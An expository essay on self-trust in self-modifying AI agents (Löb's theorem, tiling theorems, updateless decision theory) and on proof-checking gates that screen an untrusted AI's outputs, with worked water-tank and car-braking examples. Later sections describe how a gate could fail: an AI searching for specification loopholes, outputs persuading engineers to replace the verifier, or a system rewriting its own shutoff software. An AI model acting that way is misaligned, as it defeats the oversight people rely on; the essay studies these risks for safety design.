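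Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. Then ZFC can verify the contradiction, so it proves its own consistency, which makes ZFC inconsistent. Hence T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The same goes for the later theories, because if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that T₁ is inconsistent and that T₁ is consistent. The theories are also sound, since the only axiom each one adds to PA is true.

Each theory proves only that the next is consistent, not that it is sound, but for some statements this is enough. Take a statement of the form

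for every time t, a checkable property holds at t.

Suppose a statement says that some checkable property holds at every time t. If the statement were false, the property would fail at some particular time, and T₆ could check that time and prove the statement false. So if T₆ is consistent and proves the statement, the statement is true. "For every t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t" has this form, provided that the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation takes place before t. One could then, in principle, check any given t by running the computation up to that point. An agent with this goal can approve an unlimited series of successors.

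The statement "At some time, the agent presses the button" does not have this form, because no finite amount of checking can refute it. The agent could still press the button later. Fallenstein's sequence therefore gives an agent no reason to rely on a successor's proof that the button will eventually be pressed, so the argument for waiting forever fails.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that add up rewards over time. Suppose the reward U(a, t) that action a brings at time t lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor γₜ, where the discount factors have a finite sum. The claim that a proposal a is at least as good as the fallback f compares two infinite sums. It is equivalent to the claim that, for all times T and T′,

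Σ(t ≤ T) γₜU(a, t) + Σ(t > T) γₜ ≥ Σ(t ≤ T′) γₜU(f, t).

The second term is the most that the proposal could still earn after T. If the rewards, the discount factors and their total are computable fractions, each instance of this inequality can be checked with a finite calculation. For example, let the discount factors be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and suppose the fallback earns 0.5 at every step. A proposal that earns 0.4 at every step passes at first, because most of the reward could still be to come. After four steps it has earned 0.375 and can earn at most 0.0625 more, for a total of 0.4375, but the fallback has already earned about 0.469. So the comparison detects a bad proposal after finitely many steps.

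Later theories in the sequence are slightly weaker than earlier ones. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and Fallenstein shows that from some point on all the theories in the sequence have the same one. Another limitation is that PA cannot prove the general statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. An agent can approve its immediate successor but may be unable to prove that its distant descendants will always be able to approve theirs. According to Łełyk and Walsh, a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay shows that every sequence of this kind that a program can list has this limitation.

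Extending the trust to all statements along an infinite line of successors requires either theories that prove falsehoods or a sequence that no program can produce. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had earlier found an infinite sequence in which each theory proves the next one sound for every formula, but their theories, though consistent, prove some false statements. The reason follows from a theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh about statements that a checkable property always holds from some time on, such as "the greenhouse eventually warms up and then stays warm". No program can list an infinite sequence of theories that are all sound for such statements and that each prove the next one sound for them.

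### Model polymorphism

Another approach lets every version use the same theory but makes its safety claim conditional. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements this approach in HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs, in this case proofs written in higher-order logic (HOL).

Fallenstein and Kumar began with a reflection principle that works once. A formal description of HOL inside HOL already existed, along with a proof that whatever HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms. They wrote about 1,800 lines of code that build a model in which the symbols of a given statement have their ordinary meanings. If HOL proves the statement, it is true in this model, and therefore true. To show that a suitable model exists, they must assume that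 a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. The inner copy of HOL cannot use this assumption, so repeating the step requires a second, larger cardinal, as in the descending tower.

Model polymorphism removes the need to fix the number of steps in advance. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, with a new version. Their argument uses two statements. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. L(t) means that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, nested inside one another.

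1. The first version, v₀, installs a new version v only if it receives a proof in HOL that, for all t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v).
2. By the reflection principle, if such a proof exists, then for all t, L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).
3. v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it might install is safe for t updates.
4. So for all t, L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).

Someone must also check directly that v₀ behaves safely before any update, which is Safe(0, v₀). Together with step 4, this shows that for all t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v₀). This is the same kind of statement that v₀ requires about its successor, so the successor can require it of the next version. Each use of reflection requires one more cardinal but leaves one fewer update to cover, and the two changes cancel out.

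The method avoids Löb's theorem because no version proves outright that its successors are safe. Anyone who wants the unconditional conclusion has to accept L(t) for every t. That claim follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal, though set theorists use it fairly often. People would have to supply this belief from outside, once, at the start. Because the argument always counts down to zero, the method suits a property that has to hold through any finite number of updates. It doesn't suit a goal like "the button will get pressed eventually", which provides no number to count down from.

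### Probabilities in place of truth

It was the logician Alfred Tarski who proved, in 1936, that no formula of arithmetic can express "true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in this theorem, which Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found by replacing truth with probability. Their language has a symbol for the probabilities that the system itself assigns. As the *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* explains, the system satisfies a weakened reflection principle. For all fractions a and b,

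if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

In other words, the system is certain of any range that strictly contains its actual probability for φ.

The sentence G, "the probability of G is less than 1/2", shows why the principle has to use a range. If the system gave G a probability of 0.3, it would be certain that this probability is below 1/2 and therefore certain of G, so the probability would have to be 1. If it gave G a probability of 0.8, it would be certain that G is false, so the probability would have to be 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2. If the system knew this exact value, it would be certain that G is false, which again gives 0. But the principle only requires it to be certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every narrower range around 1/2. The system can therefore remain undecided about whether the value is below 1/2, which avoids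 the contradiction.

When Yudkowsky presented the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he stressed that the proof shows such a system should exist but not how to compute it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later described one that a program can approximate. The program keeps revising each probability, and the revisions converge on the right value, but nobody watching can be sure how close the current value is.

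More seriously, the procrastination paradox came back. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows this happening with a closely related device, an imaginary oracle that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose each agent in an endless line must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let pᵢ be the probability that some agent presses at step i or later. If pᵢ were less than 1, pᵢ₊₁ would be too, so agent i would press the button, making pᵢ equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so every pᵢ is 1, and every agent is free to wait. The oracle can consistently answer both that no agent presses the button and that some agent certainly does.

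The proof for Christiano's logic differs in detail but has the same outcome. Replacing proof with probability removes the contradiction that Löb's theorem produces, but it does not prevent an agent from trusting its successors too much.

### Logics that drop an assumption about belief

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) asks which ingredients of Löb's proof an agent could do without, using the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. In these logics □A means "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A". Löb's theorem follows if the agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs, believes everything that its logic proves, draws conclusions by combining its beliefs, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it does (positive introspection).

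The most popular logics meet all these conditions, and many of them also include the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every statement, including the false ones. The standard logic of belief has a similar problem, though it replaces this axiom with one saying that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this because it is an axiom, so in effect it believes in its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, it must then believe a contradiction.

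Ahrenbach does not want to forbid self-referential sentences, since people understand them, and is reluctant to give up the idea that knowledge implies truth. Ahrenbach therefore removes positive introspection, so an agent with a Löb-safe logic can know something without knowing that it knows it.

This may describe people better than the standard logics do, but it is much less useful for the agents in the tiling papers. For them □A means "T proves A", so positive introspection is fact (c) of Löb's proof, which holds for any theory strong enough to check its own proofs. Such an agent can't drop it without using a theory too weak for its task. Ahrenbach's logics keep an agent's beliefs about itself consistent, but they don't show that the agent can justify building a successor.

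### Agents that maximize expected utility

The proof-based agent must prove that every action its successor takes will be acceptable. An agent that maximizes expected utility only needs to judge whether it expects to do better by changing itself. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent would be stable. Demski and colleagues sketch such proofs in *Understanding Trust*.

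Some later work uses updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced by Wei Dai. Under UDT, an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Under most decision theories, the agent refuses once the coin has landed heads, because paying is then a pure loss. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that would refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, so its decision theory is not reflectively stable. A UDT agent would already pay, so it doesn't have this reason to rewrite itself.

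One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy for every possible observation in a single step. If the rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it, then the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have chosen the same behavior directly. The proof takes two lines, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying. An agent that has worked out its whole policy in advance never has to trust a later version of itself, so the theorem does not address the Vingean principle.

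A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but makes it harder for the agent to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, red has an expected value of $4 and green only $2, so it chooses red. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself to use UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that such situations don't arise. Their main theorem makes five assumptions.

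| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a response by self-modification is worth the same as pretending to modify oneself and giving that response anyway. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose whichever action it rates highest, though it need not know which action that is. |
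| Action Coordination | The response that looks best for the other observation on its own also belongs to the best pair of responses. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects "whichever response belongs to the best pair" to be worth at least as much as the best pair it could name. |

Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose a self-modification would force response b in some later situation. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that this modification is worth the same as leaving the code alone now and giving b later, which cannot be worth more than the best pair of responses, one now and one later. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects to do at least that well by giving the later response from the best pair, and the remaining assumptions imply that it will give this response anyway.

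Here the agent trusts its later self without knowing what it will do, as Vingean reflection requires. But the agent needs a coherent prior, meaning consistent initial probabilities, and logical omniscience, meaning that it already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call this "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The theorem holds whatever the agent values. It also allows ties, so an agent might still modify itself when it expects the change to make no difference.

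### Giving up omniscience

A real agent has to act before it has finished thinking. Demski and colleagues hope to model this with logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and others for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. By the usual standard of rationality, you should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose you money. But a bookmaker who has done more mathematics could always get you to accept such bets. Logical induction only requires that your probabilities be hard to exploit with a strategy of limited complexity and computation.

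Logical induction fits badly with updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent acts on commitments it would have made at the start, but a logical inductor's first probabilities are close to arbitrary because it has done almost no computation. A policy also has to specify what the agent does in each possible state of belief, and the inductor has not yet assigned a probability to being in its current state, because a sentence listing all its current probabilities is far longer than any it has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this second problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would produce a tiling theorem.

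*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumptions of the 2025 theorem instead. Suppose the agent's estimate of how well its later self will choose can be too low by up to ε. The agent may then prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε, because the rest of the proof does not magnify the error. If the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the results, its average error tends to zero.

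An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. An agent that errs badly in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has made 11 mistakes by round 1,024, or about 1%, and 21 by round 1,048,576, or about 0.002%. This would be an excellent record for an agent that places small bets. But if an agent may rewrite itself, a single mistake can be permanent, since the rewritten agent might not correct it.

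The proof also needs some condition to replace omniscience, and there are three options. The first is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. The second is to accept that the agent may get stuck with a suboptimal policy. The third is to commit the agent to exploring, so that it tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent can then learn the value of an irreversible self-modification without carrying it out, by giving the response that the modification would have forced and observing the result. Such exploration is harmless with red and green buttons, but an agent that controls something important should not try every combination of actions even once.

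### From self-trust to trust between people and AI

Demski has since moved away from perfecting decision theory. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of the research he supervises for this training program, he now asks when one logical inductor, a reasoner that learns with limited computing power, should come to trust another. The first represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, and the second represents the progress of AI. Both learn from observations in the ordinary way, without the commitments of UDT. He hopes the answer will eventually yield advice for engineers who work on large language models.

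This question is closer to the one people face when they decide whether to rely on AI systems that they did not design line by line and whose reasoning may differ from their own. It is also harder than the question in the 2025 theorem, where the agent that trusts and the agent it trusts share probabilities and a goal. *Tiling Without Omniscience* has the same restriction. Its proof uses a single inductor throughout, and a successor with its own inductor would require a new way to compare the two sets of estimates.

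Nobody has proved a tiling theorem for an agent that has limited computing power, learns from experience and can make extensive changes to itself. Demski and Martín Soto worked on a version of UDT for such agents, but their work did not produce a tiling theorem. Some limits on self-modification may be unavoidable, because an agent that changes itself permanently will not have seen all the consequences by any finite time, and so cannot learn from experience whether such changes are good. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain of the rule by which it makes decisions, and training a neural network does not produce a statement of such a rule.

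## Does checking proofs remove the need to predict a smarter AI?

A gate can work even if nobody knows how an AI makes its decisions, because the verifier checks only the certificate that comes with each proposal.

A parent agent in the tiling papers had to prove this about its successor B:

for every action a: if B does a, then a is acceptable.

The people who build a gate need a different statement:

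for every action a: if a has a valid certificate, then a is acceptable.

The statement about certificates doesn't refer to B, so its truth doesn't depend on how intelligent B is or what B wants. The Vingean principle, that nobody can predict a smarter agent in detail, therefore doesn't prevent us from establishing it.

The AI's intelligence still matters if the statement is slightly false. Suppose one harmful action in a billion has a valid certificate because the specification left something out. An AI that proposes actions roughly at random will probably never find it, but an AI that searches widely for the easiest way to satisfy the verifier might. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable against a strong planner.

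### Finding and checking

Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, a supercomputer or a lucky guess.

Proofs are also easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding an algorithm and a proof of its safety to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle. A few hundred lines of code can check the proof, so people need to understand only those lines, not the algorithm or the proof. The code can be this short because it checks one step at a time against the rules and the earlier steps. A longer proof takes more time to check, but the same code can check it.

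In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, any person or program may write a proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel does the final checking. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI because only the kernel has to be trustworthy.

Some properties are easier to check than others. A chess arbiter who plays badly can still check that Deep Blue's move is legal. Checking that the move wins is harder, because a certificate would need an answer to every possible reply. If the opponent has thirty replies at each turn, a win that takes five more turns requires a certificate with 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines of play. A win that takes ten more turns requires about 590 trillion. Checking each line still takes no skill at chess, but no computer could check them all in time to be useful.

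A proof-checking gate is therefore practical when showing that an action is safe is like showing that a move in a game is legal, and much less practical when it is like showing that the move wins. Sometimes a general argument can replace the long list of cases.

### A certificate for a water tank

A tank's level can range from 0 to 100, and above 100 it overflows. The inflow adds at most 5 in each time step. A controller stops the inflow whenever the level is above 90. The safety specification is that the tank never overflows, and the certificate is the claim "the level is at most 95". The verifier checks two things:

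- **The claim holds at the start.** If the tank starts at 40, it does.
- **If the claim holds now, it holds one step later.** From a level of 90 or less, the water can rise by at most 5, to 95. From a level between 90 and 95, the controller stops the inflow, so the water doesn't rise at all.

The claim therefore holds after one step, then after two, and so on forever. Since 95 is less than 100, the tank never overflows. The verifier has covered every possible pattern of inflow without simulating any.

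Finding the right claim can take some ingenuity. Suppose a faulty controller stops the inflow between 90 and 97 but starts it again above 97. The tank still never overflows, because the level never gets past 95. But the obvious claim, "the level is at most 100", fails the one-step check, since from 98 the water could rise to 103. The claim "the level is at most 95" passes. A person or an AI has to come up with the number 95, because the verifier only checks the claim it is given.

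The one-step check works no matter who designed the controller, but it requires knowing what the controller does at every level up to 95. This is easy for a rule with one input but much harder for a neural network with thousands, and Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof that such a network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable to find. She suggests training an AI to find a more compact certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. This assigns every state of the system a number that falls as the system runs, much as a ball's height falls while it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Finding a suitable function may take a great deal of computation, but checking one takes far less.

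The tank example also shows how a specification can leave something out. The specification covers only the tank's water level, so a controller that kept the level at 50 by draining the excess into the basement would still have a valid certificate.

### Proofs too long to read

The tank's certificate is short enough for anyone to check by hand. Certificates for real systems could be enormous, and people would have to act on them without reading them. Two projects completed in 2026 give good evidence that this is possible, at least in mathematics.

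Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. The published proof is 129 pages long. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote a version in Lean in 11 days, producing about six billion tokens (short pieces of text).

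According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof has no comments and, by Claude's own assessment, is not readable as mathematics.

The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it, and another then found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents might have wasted time trying to prove the lemma. But the kernel would not have accepted a proof, so the final result doesn't depend on the agents having been careful or honest.

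During the run, the software checked each theorem separately, assuming the other theorems it relied on were true. Anthropic therefore rebuilt everything as a single project afterwards and confirmed that it rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Another tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and a separately written kernel also accepted the proof. A complete rebuild takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores and needs no AI. The search took about 45 times as long and needed a very capable AI.

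The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is larger still. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote a complete Lean version of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take just over four years.

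Formal checking in Lean was stricter than decades of expert reading of the classification of finite simple groups. It uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, besides many misprints and other small errors. The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their proof avoids it by taking a different route.

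These projects show that people can rely on long proofs. But checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug in Lean, outside the kernel, that let a nonsensical proof appear to pass, although an extra axiom revealed the problem.

But neither project had to describe anything physical. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what every symbol means. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but proving that would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

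They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. It is hard to define mathematically what counts as recognizing a pedestrian correctly, but easier to define what counts as the car hitting one. Even then, the proof relies on physical assumptions that no proof assistant can check. The tank's certificate, for example, assumes that the inflow adds at most 5 and stops as soon as the controller shuts it off. If the pipe can deliver 6, the proof is still valid, but the level can reach 96.

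### From one action to a learning agent

A certificate has to cover more when the gate approves something larger. The smallest thing the gate can approve is a single action, such as opening the valve for one step. Even then, the verifier sometimes has to check more than whether the level will be at most 100 after that step. Suppose the valve is slow, so water keeps flowing for one more step after the gate orders it closed. If the level is 91, opening the valve raises it to at most 96, which is within the limit. But the next step may then bring it to 101, even if the gate orders the valve closed immediately.

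The certificate for an action must therefore show that the fallback policy could still keep the tank safe afterwards. With the slow valve, this permits opening the valve at levels up to 90. Someone must still predict what the fallback policy would do, but people wrote that policy, and it can be as simple as "close the valve". If every approved action leaves the fallback policy able to take over, the tank never overflows, whatever the AI proposes next.

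The verifier also has to account for what it has already approved. If the tank had two fast valves, each adding up to 5, then at a level of 92 either could open safely, but opening both might raise the water to 102.

The gate checks a fixed program once and then lets it run, so the certificate has to cover every input the program might ever receive. This is possible for some useful software. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct for every possible input.

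A proof like this requires the abstract reasoning that the Vingean principle calls for, since nobody can try all the inputs. But the program doesn't change while people or AI systems analyze it, and they can choose a property simpler than the program's full behavior. For example, they might examine the code that lists legal moves in a chess program and prove that the program only makes legal moves, without understanding how it chooses among them. The gate must also make sure that the program it runs is the one the certificate describes. Ammann raises this as an open problem for cases where one organization relies on another's proof.

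A system that keeps learning and choosing is much harder to approve in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot that keeps learning and adapts to the needs of the person it helps. They list a specification and a world model for the robot, but they don't explain how a guarantee given this month would still apply to what it has learned by next month. A single approval would have to cover everything the robot might do after any experience it might have. Whoever gives that approval is in much the same position as a parent agent that has to approve its successor.

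One way to avoid predicting behavior is to prove that the specification holds even in the worst case. The tank's certificate holds for any inflow up to 5, so no prediction of the inflow is needed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly, with a world model that allows a set of possible behaviors and a verifier that checks the specification against each one. This can also work for a learning system. If the system can set the valve to any position when the level is below 90, and a fixed rule closes the valve above 90, the level stays at or below 95 no matter what the system learns. The gate can approve this arrangement once, and the fixed rule then acts as a very simple gate itself.

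This works only while the fixed rule can stop every harm the system could cause. Suppose the system can also rewrite the software that closes the valve. The worst case now includes an overflow, so no certificate exists unless someone can prove that the system will never misuse this ability. That proof would have to start from how the system makes its decisions, without knowing which decisions it will make, which is the problem of Vingean reflection.

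The other option is to check every output separately. Nobody then has to predict the learning system, but this works only if a certificate can cover what each output leads to. If an AI proposes "run this learning program in the control room for a year", the certificate for that one output would have to cover a year of choices by a program that may be smarter than anyone who wrote the specification. The gate can reject the proposal, or it can require that the program's own outputs also go through the gate. Advice to people creates a similar difficulty, because they may act on it long after the gate has approved it.

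### What repeated checking costs

Checking a proof takes time. The rebuild of the Fermat proof processes roughly 600 lines a second, or about six per processor core. At that rate, one core would need two to three minutes to check a thousand-line certificate, though a dedicated checker could be faster because a rebuild also does work other than the kernel's checking. A delay of a few minutes hardly matters in planning a clinical trial, but it is far too long for steering a car.

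Slow checks limit when the gate can let water into the tank. Suppose the tank has a fast valve and each check takes three steps. If the valve stays open during the check, the water may rise by 15 before the new order takes effect, so the gate can approve opening only at levels up to 80 rather than 95. If the valve stays closed during each check and an approval lasts one step, water can flow at most a quarter of the time. Ammann wants to reduce such delays by running many checks in parallel, close to the AI that writes the proofs, and by not rechecking everything whenever someone adds a new fact. A gate can also approve a simple rule in advance, such as "any setting is allowed below 80". Then it only has to check the level.

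The gate also blocks some safe actions. If the pipe usually delivers 2 rather than 5, opening the valve at 97 would usually be harmless, but the verifier must block it because the world model allows a rise to 102. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss deliberately conservative specifications, where meeting the specification is sufficient for safety but not necessary. One such specification requires that the AI have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. An AI that met this condition would be little use for most of the work people want done.

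Refusing an action can do harm too. A valve that stays closed forever satisfies the tank's specification, but if the tank supplies fire hydrants, an empty tank is dangerous. The specification would then need a lower limit as well, and "close the valve" would no longer be a safe fallback policy.

This drawback may grow as the AI becomes more capable. A weak AI mostly proposes things that people already understand, and their world model is likely to cover these. A smarter AI may discover that a new drug is safe because of a cellular mechanism that the model leaves out. The AI could be right and still be unable to produce a valid certificate, much as a Gödel machine has to ignore an improvement whose value it cannot prove.

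Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the relevant parts of the world accurately. That may be true, but the accurate model could exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can inspect. The AI could write out the missing biology for people to add to the world model, but they would have to decide whether to believe what it wrote.

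## Does a fixed outside verifier escape Löb's theorem?

The gate that Dalrymple and colleagues describe for guaranteed-safe AI has almost the same parts as the suggester-verifier agent that Fallenstein and Soares analyzed. That agent could not approve even an identical copy of itself. If the gate can do better, one of the few differences between the two designs must explain why. The table compares them.

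| | Suggester-verifier agent (2014) | Guaranteed-safe gate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The suggester, an intelligent part of the agent that nobody fully trusts | An untrusted AI of any design |
| Who checks | The verifier, another part of the agent | The verifier, a program outside the AI |
| What the proof must show | The action is at least as good as the fallback | The output meets the safety specification in the world model |
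| Theory | T, for example ZFC | Left open |
| Fallback | A default action for each observation, such as "do nothing" | A backup system that can move things to a safe state |
| What counts as an action | What the agent does in the world, together with its own next internal state | Any output of the AI |
| Who believes the theory sound | The agent's builders, and the agent too if it is to approve a successor | The people who rely on the gate |

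Running the verifier separately from the AI protects it from tampering but doesn't escape Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove wherever the proof checker runs. If engineers moved the 2014 agent's verifier to a separate computer, the greenhouse upgrade would still need a proof that the new version's proofs are reliable. ZFC still couldn't supply one, so the verifier would reject the upgrade as before. Conversely, a gate could work on the same computer as the AI, as long as the AI couldn't alter it.

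The row on actions matters more. In the 2014 model, an action includes the state in which the agent leaves itself, so even leaving its code alone counts as choosing a successor. The value of setting the greenhouse to 20°C includes the results of everything the agent does afterwards, so a proof about that value is partly a proof about an agent that acts on proofs. The agent can therefore run into the Löbian obstacle without changing its code, as it does when it considers waiting to press the button. A gate that screens DNA sequences avoids this difficulty if the danger of one sequence doesn't depend on which sequences the gate passes later.

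### The argument that people can make

People can argue that a gate is safe in three lines:

1. The gate lets an output through only if it comes with a valid proof in T that the output is safe.
2. If T proves that an output is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every output that the gate lets through is safe.

T can prove line 1 from the gate's code. T cannot prove line 2, which is a reflection principle, but the gate works without that proof. It only checks proofs about particular outputs, and these proofs need not mention the soundness of T. The people who built the gate believe line 2 and draw the conclusion themselves.

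The builders of the 2014 agent can argue for its safety in the same way. But the agent can't make that argument about a successor, because it can use only what T proves.

In the tower of theories, the people reason in T₁ and the gate checks proofs in T₀. A self-modifying agent uses up one level with every rewrite, but if nobody ever replaces the gate, the people go down only one level, so one extra level is enough.

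The argument works under three conditions:

- No approved output alters the gate.
- The safety of an approved output does not rest on what the gate will approve later.
- People have good grounds for believing that T is sound and that the verifier really checks proofs in T.

An output can alter the gate through people as well as code. If a report persuades an engineer to install a different verifier, line 1 no longer describes the running program. A deliberate upgrade has the same effect and needs its own argument. If the belief in T is mistaken, the three lines are still a valid argument, but their conclusion may be false.

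### A plan whose second step comes later

The condition about later approvals is easy to break by accident. For example, in the tank with the slow valve, up to 5 units of water may still flow in during the step after the gate orders the valve closed. Suppose the tank also has two drains, one into a river and one into a pond, and each can remove 10 units per step. Rain may fill the river or the pond, but never both, so nobody knows until the next step which drain will be safe. The fallback policy closes the valve and leaves both drains shut.

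When the water level is 94, the AI proposes to open the valve now and choose a drain at the next step. The level may reach 99 after one step. If the gate then orders the valve closed and approves a drain, the level ends at 94 or less. Under the fallback policy, the level may instead reach 104, which would overflow the tank.

The AI might argue that the gate approves only safe outputs, so its choice of drain will be safe, so opening the valve now is safe. To turn this into a certificate, it would have to prove in T that

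for every output y: if T proves that y is safe, then y is safe.

This is line 2 of the people's argument again, and T cannot prove it. An engineer who trusts T might accept the AI's reasoning, but the gate must reject it.

The reasoning also has a gap unrelated to Löb's theorem. Even if everything the gate approves is safe, the AI might not find a certificate for either drain in time, and the fallback policy would then let the tank overflow. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this gap in their argument for a successor by requiring the new fallback policy to do well enough on its own.

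The AI could instead write out the later choice in advance: "open the valve, then close it and drain into the river if the river is low, and otherwise into the pond". This is a fixed program, and one certificate can cover both cases. Longer plans are harder to write out. With ten possible readings at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences, so the AI would need a compact rule that covers many of them.

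The gate could instead use Fallenstein's infinite sequence of theories, with theory Tₙ at step n. A certificate could then rely on proofs that the gate will accept at step n + 1, at least when those proofs show that something checkable holds at every time. The gate would still need a fallback policy that works when no proof arrives.

### Requiring a safe fallback

Control engineers have a simpler remedy, which extends the rule for the slow valve to any system. Every approved action must leave the fallback policy able to keep the system safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods based on this idea and defines it precisely. The safe set C contains all the acceptable states. Once the system is in a smaller set, S₀, the fallback policy can keep it there forever. A state is recoverable if the fallback policy, starting from that state, keeps the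 system in C for a fixed time and leaves it in S₀ at the end.

For a car, C might contain every state in which it isn't touching anything, and S₀ the states in which it is stopped somewhere safe. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a policy of braking to a halt prevents a collision only if the car is far enough from the obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres from a wall, its state is recoverable. At 35 metres it is still in C, because it hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the wall by braking.

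The argument for safety is an induction:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. The gate approves an action only if every outcome that the world model allows is a recoverable state.
3. If the gate approves nothing, the fallback policy takes over and leads from one recoverable state to another.
4. So the system is always in a recoverable state, and every recoverable state is in C.

A certificate for an action now only has to show that the fallback policy would work from the resulting state. Since the fallback policy is a fixed program, the certificate doesn't have to mention the gate's later approvals, and T can prove the claim without a reflection principle. People then use the induction to conclude that the system will always be safe. In the tank, the gate blocks opening the valve at 94 because closing it at the next step might be too late.

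*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) applies this rule to a controller that learns from experience. The system uses the learned controller when the next state is recoverable, and the fallback policy otherwise. Random disturbances make it hard to show that a state is recoverable in every case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore requires only that each state be recoverable with high probability. The remaining risks can compound over many steps, as errors do over many rewrites.

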